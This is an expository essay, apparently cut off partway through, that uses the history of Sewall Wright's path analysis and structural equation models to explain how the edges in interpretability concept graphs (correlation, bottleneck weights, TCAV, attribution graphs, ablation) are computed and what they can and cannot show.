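# What the disputes over path analysis teach about reading concept graphs of neural networks

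## What path diagrams and concept graphs are

Path analysis is a statistical method that uses data on how variables vary together to estimate how strongly they affect one another. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced it in 1918. The user draws a path diagram, in which the variables are nodes and arrows run from cause to effect, and calculates a number for each arrow. Biologists used the method first. Sociologists took it up in the 1960s, and it later grew into the larger family of structural equation models.

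Concept graphs look much like path diagrams but are newer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, draw them to summarise how a network arrives at its outputs. Some nodes are human-readable properties, such as "striped", and others are answers the network can give, such as "zebra". A number on each edge measures how the two nodes it connects are related. Someone who sees an arrow from "striped" to "zebra" will probably think that stripes make the network more likely to answer "zebra", and may also take the arrow to mean something about zebras themselves. Whether either reading is correct depends on how researchers obtained the arrow and its number, and scientists have argued over that question for path diagrams for a century.

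### Correlation, regression and the path coefficient

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. At 1 or −1, the data fall exactly on a straight line, which rises for 1 and falls for −1. At 0, the variables have no linear relationship. A correlation has no direction, so the correlation of height with weight is the same as the correlation of weight with height.

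A regression coefficient has a direction, but only in the sense that one variable is used to predict another. In a regression of income on years of schooling, the coefficient is the average difference in income between people who differ by one year of school. If the equation has several predictors, the coefficient on schooling (now a partial regression coefficient) is that difference among people who are alike on all the other predictors. *As Others See Us* (Freedman, 1987), a critical review of path analysis, uses an invented example in which a regression of the logarithm of income on schooling gives a coefficient of 0.05, so each additional year of school goes with about 5% more income. Sending people back to school for a year would not necessarily raise their incomes by 5%, because family background affects both schooling and income, and the coefficient includes part of its effect.

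A path diagram is a set of equations in graphical form. Every variable with arrows pointing into it has its own equation, and each arrow stands for one term. If X and Z are the direct causes of Y, the equation is

Y = p(X→Y) · X + p(Z→Y) · Z + U

where U, the disturbance, stands for everything else that moves Y. Some authors draw U as a loose arrow with no variable at its tail, and some leave it out. A curved, double-headed arrow joins two variables that go together for reasons the author makes no attempt to explain.

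The numbers p are path coefficients. Authors usually standardise the variables first, subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all the variables have the same spread. A path coefficient of 0.4 then means that when the cause goes up by one standard deviation and the other causes are held fixed, the effect goes up by 0.4 of a standard deviation. This coefficient equals the ordinary partial regression coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the effect. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022), a textbook appendix on the method, derives this conversion.

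Arithmetically, a path coefficient is a regression coefficient in standard units. The arrow adds a claim about how the data arose, and that claim can change the numbers a good deal. Wright showed this in *Statistical Methods in Biology* with data that the psychologist Burks had collected on about 200 adopted children and about 100 children living with their own parents. When he regressed the child's IQ on the parents' IQ and the quality of the home, the coefficient for the home was +0.35 among the adopted children and −0.13 among the others. If these coefficients were effects, a good home would help adopted children and slightly harm the others. Wright thought the equations were fine for prediction but that nobody had any right to interpret them biologically.

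The regression left out the child's heredity, which should be unrelated to the adoptive parents and their home among the adopted children but is correlated with both parents and home among the others. Once Wright added heredity to the diagram as a cause of the child's IQ, the same effect of the home (a path coefficient of 0.29 in the adopted group) was compatible with both sets of correlations, and the contradiction disappeared. This reconciliation relies on the strong assumption that heredity and the measured home together account for all the variation in the children's IQ.

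### The rule that connects arrows to correlations

Nobody observes a path coefficient. What an investigator has is correlations, and Wright's method works because a simple rule connects the two. For two variables X and Y,

r(X, Y) = sum, over every direct cause Z of Y, of p(Z→Y) × r(X, Z)

where r is a correlation. In words: take each direct cause of Y, multiply its coefficient by its correlation with X, and add up the results. X may itself be one of the direct causes, in which case its correlation with itself is 1.

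To prove the rule, we multiply both sides of the equation for Y by X and average over the population. For standardised variables the average of a product is a correlation, so the left side becomes r(X, Y) and each term on the right except the last becomes a coefficient times a correlation. The last term is the average of X times the disturbance U, which must be zero for the rule to hold. It is zero if X and U are uncorrelated. Freedman lists conditions that guarantee they are uncorrelated: Y is not a cause of X, no variable causes itself, even indirectly, and the disturbances are independent of one another and of the variables that have no causes in the diagram.

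Take a diagram with three variables. Z affects X with a coefficient of 0.5, X affects Y with a coefficient of 0.4, and Z also affects Y directly with a coefficient of 0.3. Z is the only direct cause of X, so their correlation is 0.5. Y has two direct causes, and the rule gives

r(Z, Y) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.50

r(X, Y) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

A person can apply the rule repeatedly by tracing every route between the two variables on the diagram, multiplying the coefficients along each route, and adding the products. A route may run backwards along arrows and then forwards, but never forwards and then backwards, because two causes of the same effect need not be correlated. It may include at most one double-headed arrow.

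| Pair | Routes and their products | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z and X | Z → X: 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Z and Y | Z → Y: 0.3; Z → X → Y: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.50 |
| X and Y | X → Y: 0.4; X ← Z → Y: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.55 |

The example also illustrates three terms needed to discuss causal arrows. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If someone intervenes to raise X by one standard deviation, Y goes up by 0.4 on average, not 0.55, because the other 0.15 of the correlation comes from Z, which affects both X and Y and which the intervention doesn't change. Z is a confounder here. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate beyond any effect of one on the other, and it can do so even when neither affects the other. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. X is a mediator between Z and Y, and it carries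 0.2 of the 0.50.

In practice, an investigator works in the other direction, measuring the three correlations, drawing the diagram, and solving for the coefficients. With p for the arrow from X to Y and q for the arrow from Z to Y, the equations are 0.55 = p + 0.5q and 0.50 = 0.5p + q, which give p = 0.4 and q = 0.3. The two causes together then account for 37% of the variance of Y (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.50), and the disturbance accounts for the other 63%. But an investigator who never thought of Z and drew a single arrow from X to Y would have put 0.55 on it from the same data, with equally correct arithmetic. The coefficients are conditional on the diagram, which the investigator has to assume before calculating them.

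### Wright's guinea pigs

Wright worked out an early form of the method in 1918, using bone measurements from rabbits. According to *The Reticular Action Model* (Boker, 2018), the first path diagram in print came two years later, in a study of piebald guinea pigs, whose coats are a patchwork of white and colour. Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in the pattern came from heredity and how much from the environment. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) explains that a controlled experiment could not settle this, and neither could a correlation, which lumps together all the paths that connect two variables.

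Wright drew two littermates and gave the coat pattern of each one three causes: H, the animal's genetic constitution; E, the environment that the whole litter shares; and D, everything else, which Wright took to be mostly irregularity in development. Call their coefficients h, e and d. If the three causes are independent and nothing is missing, their squares are shares of the variance and add up to one:

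h² + e² + d² = 1

The second equation comes from tracing routes between the littermates. One route runs from the first animal's coat back to its genes, back through a germ cell to one parent, and forward through another germ cell to the second animal's genes and coat. A matching route runs through the other parent. The third runs through the shared environment. If a is the coefficient from a germ cell to the offspring's genes and b the coefficient from a parent's genes to a germ cell, the correlation between littermates is

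r = 2a²b²h² + e²

These two equations have five unknowns, and only r is measured. Wright obtained a and b from Mendel's laws, which describe how a parent's genes pass into germ cells and from there into offspring. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* shows that ab is one half when mating is random, so the equation for r becomes r = h²/2 + e². That leaves h, e and d, and one more equation is enough to find them. It comes from the correlation between a parent and its offspring. A parent does not share the litter's environment, so the two are correlated only through their genes, and their correlation is h²/2.

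In a randomly mating group, Wright found that heredity determined 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern and developmental irregularity 57.5%, which leaves about 0.3% for the shared environment. The corresponding path coefficients are roughly 0.65, 0.76 and 0.05. With these values, the equations give a correlation of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between littermates. Littermates had shared a womb but were hardly more alike than a parent and its young, so the estimated share for their common environment is close to zero.

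The 57.5% assigned to D is a remainder, which Wright called "developmental irregularity". Boker labels the same node "unique environment", the modern term for whatever happens to one animal and not to its littermates. The calculation would give the same number under either name.

Even so, Wright was in an unusually good position to draw arrows. Breeding experiments had established the laws that supplied a and b. He also knew which way the arrows should point, because an animal's genes affect its coat and not the reverse. His model still assumed that effects are linear and additive and that the three causes are independent. In 1922 Henry Niles, a follower of the statistician Karl Pearson, objected to the very idea of setting up such a diagram in advance. Freedman's later quarrel with the social sciences was also about assumptions.

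### Sociology and structural equation models

The method attracted little attention outside genetics for decades. *Fifty Years of Structural Equation Modeling* (Bollen, Fisher and colleagues, 2022) traces its move into the social sciences to two sociologists. Hubert Blalock published a book on causal inference without experiments in 1961, and Otis Dudley Duncan presented Wright's technique to sociologists in 1966. *Otis Dudley Duncan, quantitative sociologist par excellence* (Goodman, 2007) names Duncan as the leader in bringing it into sociology. The best-known application is Blau and Duncan's *The Process of Stratification* (1967), which modelled how men come by their occupations. Its basic model has five variables: the father's education and occupation, and the son's education, first job and occupation in 1962. The arrows into the son's education have coefficients of 0.310 from the father's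 education and 0.279 from the father's occupation, according to a summary, *Blau & Duncan’s Status Attainment Path Model*. These arrows had no support comparable to Mendel's laws. Duncan wrote in 1966 that the method was for interpretation and did not purport to discover causes.

Structural equation models (SEMs) added two things. The first was latent variables, quantities such as intelligence or job satisfaction that nobody measures directly. The researcher draws a latent variable as a node with arrows to several measurements, such as test scores or survey answers, and estimates its relations to other variables from how those measurements vary together. Psychologists had been inferring latent variables from measurements since the early 1900s. *An overview of structural equation modeling* (Tarka, 2017) credits Karl Jöreskog, Keesling and Wiley with independently combining this practice with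 equations like Wright's. In the 1970s, Jöreskog's computer program LISREL made the combined method practical for ordinary researchers.

The other addition was systematic testing of fit, which compares the correlations a diagram implies with those in the data. Deleting the arrow from Z to Y in the example above leaves the chain Z → X → Y. The best coefficients for the chain, 0.5 and 0.55, imply a correlation of 0.275 between Z and Y. The correlation in the data is 0.50, so the chain fails the test in any reasonably large sample. A good fit is weaker evidence for a diagram than a bad fit is against it. The original diagram has three coefficients for three correlations and can reproduce any three correlations exactly, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it is correct.

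### The inside of a network as a graph

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and passes it through many layers of simple calculation. Each layer contains units. For a given photograph, each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. The last layer computes a class score, also called a logit, for each possible answer, such as "zebra", "horse" or "tiger". The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units so that the right class tends to get the highest score.

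The units in a neural network come without labels. A concept is a human-readable property, such as "striped", that a researcher has matched to something in the network. The match may be to a single unit whose activation is high on photographs of striped things, to a direction (a weighted sum of many units' activations), or to a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In each case someone chose the word, usually after looking at inputs on which the activation was high.

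A concept graph is a diagram whose nodes are concepts and outputs, joined by edges. Suppose a researcher studying a classifier for animal photographs has found one activation that tracks stripes and another that tracks grass. The graph has three nodes ("stripes", "grass" and the class score for "zebra") and a concept-to-class edge from each concept to the score. If the edge from stripes is labelled 0.8 and the edge from grass 0.4, a reader could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network relies twice as much on stripes as on grass.

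That conclusion could be quite wrong. Suppose the numbers on the edges are plain correlations, calculated over a few thousand photographs. Zebras tend to stand in grass, so in these photographs the two activations go together, with a correlation of 0.5, say. Suppose also that the zebra score depends on the stripes activation with a coefficient of 0.8, does not depend on the grass activation at all, and otherwise depends only on things unrelated to either one. Wright's rule then gives the correlation between grass and the zebra score:

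0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.4

So the graph has an edge of 0.4 from grass to zebra even though the network does not use grass to compute that score. Edges calculated another way would have different numbers and meanings, and a reader cannot tell from the drawing how the edges were calculated.

The causal vocabulary mostly carries over to neural networks. In this example, the scene in the photograph is a confounder because a picture of the savanna tends to contain both a zebra and grass, and so raises both activations. Networks are full of mediators, since earlier layers affect the output only through later ones. If units near the input respond to thin dark lines, and the stripes activation depends on those units, then stripes are a mediator between them and the zebra score. Researchers can also intervene by overwriting an activation while the network is running and letting the later layers compute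 with the new value. An ablation is an intervention that removes part of the computation, for example by setting an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the imagined classifier, ablating grass would not change the zebra score, while ablating stripes would lower it on photographs of zebras.

A researcher can run a network twice on the same photograph, changing a single activation the second time, and compare the two scores. Blau and Duncan could not run a comparable experiment, because they had no way to give a man a different father and observe how his life changed.

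### Claims about the network and claims about the world

Wright's path diagrams were about guinea pigs, and Blau and Duncan's were about American men, so an arrow in either, read causally, can only be a claim about the world. An arrow in a concept graph, read causally, could be a claim about the world or about the neural network, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

A claim about the network is that changing a concept inside the network would change its output. "Stripes raise the zebra score" is an example, and an ablation gives direct evidence about it. A claim about the world is that changing the property in reality would change the outcome that the class stands for. The claim about the network can be true even when the claim about the world is false, as it is for stripes and zebras. Painting stripes on a horse does not turn it into a zebra, and a zebra born without stripes is still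 a zebra.

Readers are more likely to misinterpret a concept graph when the class is an event that people want to prevent than when it is an animal such as a zebra. Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict from chest scans which patients will die within a month, and a concept graph of the network has a strong edge from "chest drain" to "death". Researchers ablate the concept and the predicted risk drops, which is strong evidence that the network's prediction depends on it. Pulling out the drains would still be a terrible idea. Doctors insert them in patients who are already very ill, so a drain indicates danger without causing it, and a network trained to predict deaths will use any good indicator.

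A cause in the world can also have no matching edge in a network's concept graph. Smoking causes fatal lung disease, but the graph cannot have an edge from smoking to death if the network never receives a patient's smoking history and nothing in its activations tracks it. The missing edge reflects the network and its training data, and is not evidence that smoking is safe.

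## How the edges from concepts to classes are computed

The edge of 0.4 from grass to "zebra" in the imagined classifier was a correlation. Researchers have at least four other ways to compute a concept-to-class edge, and the choice can change the graph completely. The differences are easy to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

It has two concepts, a and c. Each equals 1 if the concept is present in a photograph and 0 if it is absent. The network computes a single class score,

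s = relu(2a − 1)

where relu, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. The score is therefore 1 when a is present and 0 when it is absent. The network ignores c, but c tends to occur in the same photographs as a. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 450 contain both concepts, 450 contain neither, 50 contain only a and 50 contain only c. The correlation between a and c is then 0.8.

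| Number on the edge to the score | From a | From c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with the score over the 1,000 photographs | 1 | 0.8 |
| Weight in the formula | 2 | 0 |
| TCAV score: share of the class's photographs in which a small step towards the concept raises the score | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Activation times derivative, in a photograph with both concepts | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in the score when the concept is set to 0, in the same photograph | 1 | 0 |

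The arithmetic in every row is correct, but someone who saw only the first row would conclude that c matters to the network almost as much as a.

### Correlation and co-occurrence

To compute a correlation edge, a researcher needs a set of inputs and, for each one, the concept's activation and the class score. The edge is the correlation between the two:

r = average of (standardised activation × standardised score)

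If only presence and absence matter, a common alternative is the Jaccard index,

J = (number of inputs with both) / (number of inputs with at least one)

In the toy network, 450 photographs have both c and a positive score, and 550 have at least one of the two, so J is about 0.82.

Neither number measures a causal effect. As with grass and the zebra score, Wright's rule accounts for the whole correlation of 0.8 without any effect of c. The edge also depends on which photographs the researcher used. In a collection where a and c occurred independently, the same network would have an edge of 0 from c.

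In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a graph of this kind for a language model, along with a second graph meant to show mechanism. They ran a biology textbook through the model and recorded the activations of its SAE features. They filtered out the many features that respond to punctuation, formatting or generic phrasing, partly by comparing the biology book with textbooks on history and geology. They counted a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation there passed a threshold chosen for that feature. Then they computed the Jaccard index for each pair of features and kept the strongest edges. All their nodes are concepts, but the same formula would work equally well between a concept and a class.

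They also label each edge with a short phrase describing the relation, using sentences in which both features are active. In one example, an edge links a feature described as "yellow" and a feature for national parks. Most of the sentences used for this edge were about Yellowstone, so the edge comes from a place name and has little to do with colour.

In Winnicki and colleagues' sentence-level graph, 87% of the total edge weight joins features that belong mainly to the same chapter. This is good evidence that the graph follows the book's topics, although the filtering had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. It is much weaker evidence about how the model computes. A textbook that discusses lungs and oxygen in the same sentences would probably produce an edge between "lungs" and "oxygen" in any network that had a feature for each. Winnicki and colleagues claim only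 that these edges show which concepts tend to appear together.

### Weights in a concept bottleneck model

Computing a correlation edge requires no knowledge of the network's insides. At the other extreme, engineers design the network so that they can read the edges off it. This design is called the concept bottleneck model, and *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Koh and colleagues (2020). *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. The first part turns an image into a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second part predicts the class from those scores alone.

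In the simplest version the second part is a single linear layer. The score for class k is then

s_k = b_k + w_k1 · c_1 + w_k2 · c_2 + …

where c_1, c_2 and so on are the concept scores, and training sets the constant b_k and the weights. The edge from concept j to class k is the weight w_kj.

This equation has the same form as the ones behind a path diagram, but it has no disturbance term, because the class score depends only on the scores of the listed concepts. The equation is also not an assumption, since the network uses it to compute the class score. The weight is therefore the exact causal effect on the class score of raising this concept score by 1 while holding the other concept scores fixed, and it is the same for every image. The weight does not show how a change to the image would affect the concept scores. Painting stripes onto a photographed horse, for example, might change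 the scores for "striped", "horse" and "painted" all at once.

The sizes of the weights also depend on the units of the concept scores. If an engineer doubles every score for "striped" and halves its weights, the predictions stay the same but the edges from "striped" shrink by half. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its concept score removes this dependence on units, and is one step in converting a regression coefficient into a path coefficient.

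The toy network is almost a bottleneck model, with weights of 2 on a and 0 on c. Without the relu, its score would be 2a − 1. In a photograph where a is present, four of the five methods (the weight, the derivative, the activation times the derivative, and the effect of ablation) would then give 2. The relu breaks this agreement because when a goes from 1 to 0, the relu's input drops from 1 to −1, but the score stops falling at 0.

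Early bottleneck models needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Xu and colleagues describe two later versions that avoid most of this work. Post-hoc bottleneck models keep an existing network and train only the final layer. Label-free models can use a pretrained model that represents images and text in the same space, and compute a concept score by comparing the image with a description of the concept. They also have sparse final layers, in which most weights are zero, so each class has only a few edges.

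Xu and colleagues' version adds edges between concepts. The network learns a table of connection strengths, and before it predicts a class, it updates each concept's activation three times by mixing in the activations of connected concepts. This improved accuracy. A post-hoc model, for example, went from 79.0% to 89.3% on a dataset of flower species and from 73.8% to 77.1% on a dataset of bird species.

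The improvement makes the edges harder to read. The final predictor is now a small multi-layer network, so no single weight connects a concept to a class, and the effect of one concept can depend on which others are present. The new edges between concepts also need careful reading. Xu and colleagues motivate them by saying that changing one concept will inherently affect related concepts, and they mention that wings and a beak imply feathers. This is true inside their network wherever two concepts are connected, because the mixing step lets one activation alter the other. But having a beak does not cause a bird to have feathers. Training turned a regularity in photographs into a causal link that exists only inside the network.

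### TCAV and the sign of a derivative

Most networks have no concept layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an influential early way to get concept-to-class edges from an ordinary trained network. Its running example uses stripes as the concept and zebras as the class.

The user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough in some of their tests) and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two groups of activations apart. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. For each photograph x of a zebra, the user computes the directional derivative

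S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε

Here f(x) is the list of activations in the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the "striped" direction. The edge is the share of zebra photographs in which this rate is positive:

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

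Any set of pictures yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV paper applied the method to two well-known image classifiers and found high scores for stripes with zebras and for red with fire engines. It also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron". The paper then tested the method on four networks trained on photographs with captions written into the image, where the captions were wrong at different rates. A network that relies on captions should do badly on photographs without them, so accuracy on those photographs gave an independent check. The TCAV scores closely matched this check for cabs and cucumbers. This is better support than most edges have, but it covers only two classes in a contrived dataset.

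A TCAV score is the fraction of a class's photographs for which a tiny push in the concept's direction would raise the class score. It doesn't measure how much the class score would rise. If a push toward stripes always raises the zebra score, the TCAV score is 1, whether the network barely responds to stripes or uses little else. Kim and colleagues note that only the sign of the response counts and that other measures could use its size. An edge of 1.0 is therefore not twice as strong as an edge of 0.5, which is the neutral value in their test.

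A less obvious difficulty is that a concept's TCAV score can depend on how the researcher computes its vector. Suppose the toy network's class photographs all contain a, and take the two activations (a, c) as the layer. The derivative with respect to a is 2 in all of these photographs, so a gets a TCAV score of 1. One common way to compute the vector for c is to subtract the average activations of photographs without c from those of photographs with it. Among the photographs with c, a is present in 90%, and among those without c, in 10%. The vector for c is therefore (0.8, 1), and the directional derivative along it is 2 × 0.8 + 0 × 1 = 1.6. This is positive for every class photograph, so c gets a TCAV score of 1 even though the network ignores it. A linear classifier that separates the two groups with the widest possible margin instead gives the vector (0, 1). The derivative along this vector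 is 0, so the TCAV score is also 0.

According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV software uses a widest-margin classifier by default, while a later tool called Visual-TCAV uses the difference of averages. *ConEx* (2026), which uses concept vectors to map the important regions of an image, also uses the difference of averages, on the grounds that it is more robust to perturbations than a trained classifier. This robustness is an advantage because noise in a few example pictures can tilt a classifier's boundary. But the difference of averages picks up everything that correlates with the concept in the example pictures, including things the network uses.

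Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, objected that a TCAV score captures only the correlation between a concept and the output. This is partly right, because the direction in which the researcher takes the derivative comes from correlations in the example pictures. But the derivative in a given direction is a fact about how the network computes its score, and it would be the same whatever example pictures the researcher had collected.

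They themselves proposed testing whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class. A concept is necessary if every image that the network puts in the class has the concept, and sufficient if every image with the concept ends up in the class. They said explicitly that they wanted the causal relations a network has learned, not those in its training data. But these definitions describe how sets of images overlap, which is a form of co-occurrence. In the toy network, the score does not depend on c, yet 90% of the photographs with a positive score contain c and 90% of the photographs with c have a positive score, so c is close to both necessary and sufficient for a positive score. Another part of their method is sounder. They train a copy of the network's later layers to detect the concept. If even this copy fails, they argue, the network's own later layers cannot have used the concept.

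Recent work has mostly tried to make TCAV faster and more stable. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove a simple result about the last hidden layer of a network, where only a linear layer remains before the class scores. The directional derivative there is

S(x) = w_k · v

which is the sum, over all the units in the layer, of the unit's weight for class k times its entry in the concept vector. The photograph x has dropped out. The derivative is the same for every input, so with any one concept vector the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1. At this layer TCAV amounts to a bottleneck-style weight with everything removed except its sign.

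Aslam and colleagues use this shortcut to estimate TCAV scores at slightly earlier layers without computing any derivatives. Across five datasets and four network designs, agreement with the last hidden layer mostly stayed above 0.75 for the four layers before it. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the scores, so even at 0.75 the scores differ by 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

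The sign also makes the score unstable, as Schnoor and colleagues show. If a concept has almost no effect, tiny errors in the vector can flip S(x) from positive to negative, and the TCAV score jumps with it. Collecting more example pictures makes the vector more accurate but does not stop the jumping. They replace the yes-or-no count with

α-TCAV score = average over the class's inputs of Φ(α · S(x))

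where Φ is a smooth curve, the cumulative normal distribution, that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant α sets how steep the curve is. With a derivative of 0, concept c would now get the neutral value of 0.5, whereas the original method gives it 0, the same as a concept that always lowers the score. For one choice of α, the result is the probability that the concept's true effect on the output is positive. This is a clearer statement of what an edge means than most papers offer, but it is still a statement about direction. A score of 0.99 could belong to a very small effect.

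### Attribution graphs

While TCAV summarises a whole class, the method behind the best-known recent graphs of language models works on one input at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the result an attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing*. The "classes" are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own score. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph shows how features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to the score for "DAG".

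The method computes its edges on a simplified copy of the model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. To build it, the researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the SAE learns to predict a block's output from the activations the block receives, rather than reproducing those activations, so its features can stand in for part of the model's computation. For a given prompt, the researchers replace the original blocks with these features, add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. On that prompt, the copy's outputs match the original model's exactly.

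With these substitutions, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of its linear connection to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the feature applies its threshold. Each edge therefore shows how much of that input came from one source. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, and with their usual settings they remove about nine nodes in ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

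In the toy network, the edge from a is 1 × 2 = 2 when a is present and 0 × 2 = 0 when it is absent. The edge of 2 is larger than the score of 1 because a contributes 2 to the number that enters the relu, and the constant in the formula subtracts 1. Someone who read the edge as the effect of removing a would expect the score to fall by 2, but it would fall by only 1. The edge from c is 0 in every photograph because its connection has a strength of 0.

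Sources often affect the output through several other features, so Ameisen and colleagues also calculate a measure of total influence. They drop the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the products along every route. If A is the table of scaled edges, the influences are

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers routes of one length. This is close to Wright's method of tracing routes forward along a path diagram, except for the missing signs. If one route raises the score and another lowers it by the same amount, they cancel in a path diagram, but here both add to the influence.

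Changing a feature with high influence may not have the expected result. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, developed a way to automatically sort an attribution graph's features into named concepts. They then tried to make a model answer "Austin" to questions about the capitals of the other 49 US states. Swapping the features in the relevant concepts worked for 40 states, while swapping the features with the highest influence worked for 6.

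The creators of attribution graphs apply the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper says that edges represent "causal interactions" between features, but also that the graphs only provide hypotheses about the underlying model. The PyPI page for an open-source version of the tools, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, calls the edges direct effects.

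These descriptions are compatible if one distinguishes between the two models. In the local replacement model, an edge is a direct causal contribution, because the researchers built that model and know its equations. Finding out whether the original model works the same way requires interventions on the original. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing the features involved. They chose this example because it worked, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

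A graph for one prompt doesn't show what a feature usually does, and attempts to build a general graph have brought co-occurrence back in. The natural choice for a general edge is the connection strength V(i→j) between two features, which is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest strengths joined features with no apparent relation, often features that were never active together and so could not affect each other in practice. They therefore multiplied each strength by a measure of joint activity:

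general edge = V(i→j) × average(a_i × a_j) / average(a_j)

The strongest edges made much more sense after this change. But Ameisen and colleagues also report that many edges with very small connection strengths became strong. A high number on an edge may mean that one feature strongly affects the other, or it may mostly reflect that the two tend to be active together.

Winnicki and colleagues faced the same choice and drew two separate graphs. Their second graph runs from SAE features in one layer of the model to SAE features in the next, with a transcoder between them. An edge from feature p to feature q on a given sentence is

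F(p→q) = sum over tokens i and transcoder features k of: [p active on i] × R(p, k) × t(i, k) × W(k, q) × [q active on i]

Each square bracket is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. R measures how well p matches what transcoder feature k reads, t is the activation of k, and W measures how strongly the output of k pushes towards q. Negative values of R and W count as zero, so a feature that suppresses another has no edge to it.

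These edges are more informative than co-occurrence. A feature like c, which is often active at the right time but isn't read by anything in the transcoder, gets an edge of 0. Still, the edges don't divide up credit as attribution edges do. If two source features both match what k reads, the formula multiplies each one's edge by the full activation of k, including the part that came from the other feature. The edges into q therefore need not add up to the input q received.

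Winnicki and colleagues write that an edge in the second graph is stronger evidence than a correlation between features but "not a literal claim of unique causal structure" in the model. They test how readable the graphs are and how well the graphs recover the textbook's organisation. They do not report ablating a feature to see whether the features it points to change. They say the most important extension of their method would be to compute edges by attribution.

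### Ablation

An ablation edge is the class score from a normal run of the network minus the score from a run with the concept's activation at 0:

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with the concept set to 0)

The edge from a concept to a class measures the concept's causal effect in the network, which is how much lower the class score would have been if the concept's activation had been off. In the toy network, this effect is 1 for a and 0 for c, and c's effect stays 0 however strongly c correlates with a.

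The edge's value still depends on choices that a drawing usually leaves out. One is which photographs to average over. Ablating a lowers the score by 1 in the photographs that contain it and has no effect in the rest, so the average is 1 over the photographs with a and 0.5 over all 1,000. Another choice is the replacement value. Some researchers replace an activation with its average, because an activation of exactly 0 may never have occurred in the network. Here the average of a is 0.5, so the score falls to relu(0) = 0, and the edge over the photographs with a is still 1. If 80% of the photographs contained a, the score would fall only to relu(0.6) = 0.6, and that edge would shrink to 0.4.

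A derivative can overstate or understate the effect of a large change such as an ablation, because it measures only the effect of very small changes to the network's current state. When a is present, the derivative of 2 overstates the effect of removing it. When a is absent, the derivative is 0, because a slight increase in a leaves the relu at 0, yet switching a fully on would raise the score by 1.

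Derivatives remain popular because one backward pass gives them for every concept, while ablation needs a new run of the network for each one. They can also be a reasonable guide to the effects of ablation. Ameisen and colleagues ablated the features in the attribution graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influences they had calculated. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the two sets of numbers, was 0.72. Larger calculated influences therefore tended to go with larger effects, but the correlation doesn't measure whether the calculated sizes were right.

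An ablation edge also includes every route from the concept to the output, while an attribution edge includes only the direct one. In the three-variable example from the first section, changing Z by one unit and letting X respond has a total effect on Y of 0.5, of which 0.2 goes through X. If a researcher writes 0.5 on the arrow from Z to Y and keeps the arrows through X, tracing the routes by Wright's method gives 0.7, which counts the indirect effect twice.

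## Assumptions that the arrows leave unstated

To read an edge as an effect, the reader has to know the formula behind it and also accept assumptions that the graph does not show, for example that the drawing leaves out nothing important. Critics of path analysis began attacking such assumptions in 1922, and most of their objections apply in some form to concept graphs.

### Niles against Wright

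Niles had adopted Pearson's view that causation is only perfect correlation. According to Dong, Pearson put all relationships on one scale, from complete independence to complete dependence. He reserved the word "causation" for complete dependence, which he held that nothing in our experience reaches. On this view, an arrow can express only correlation.

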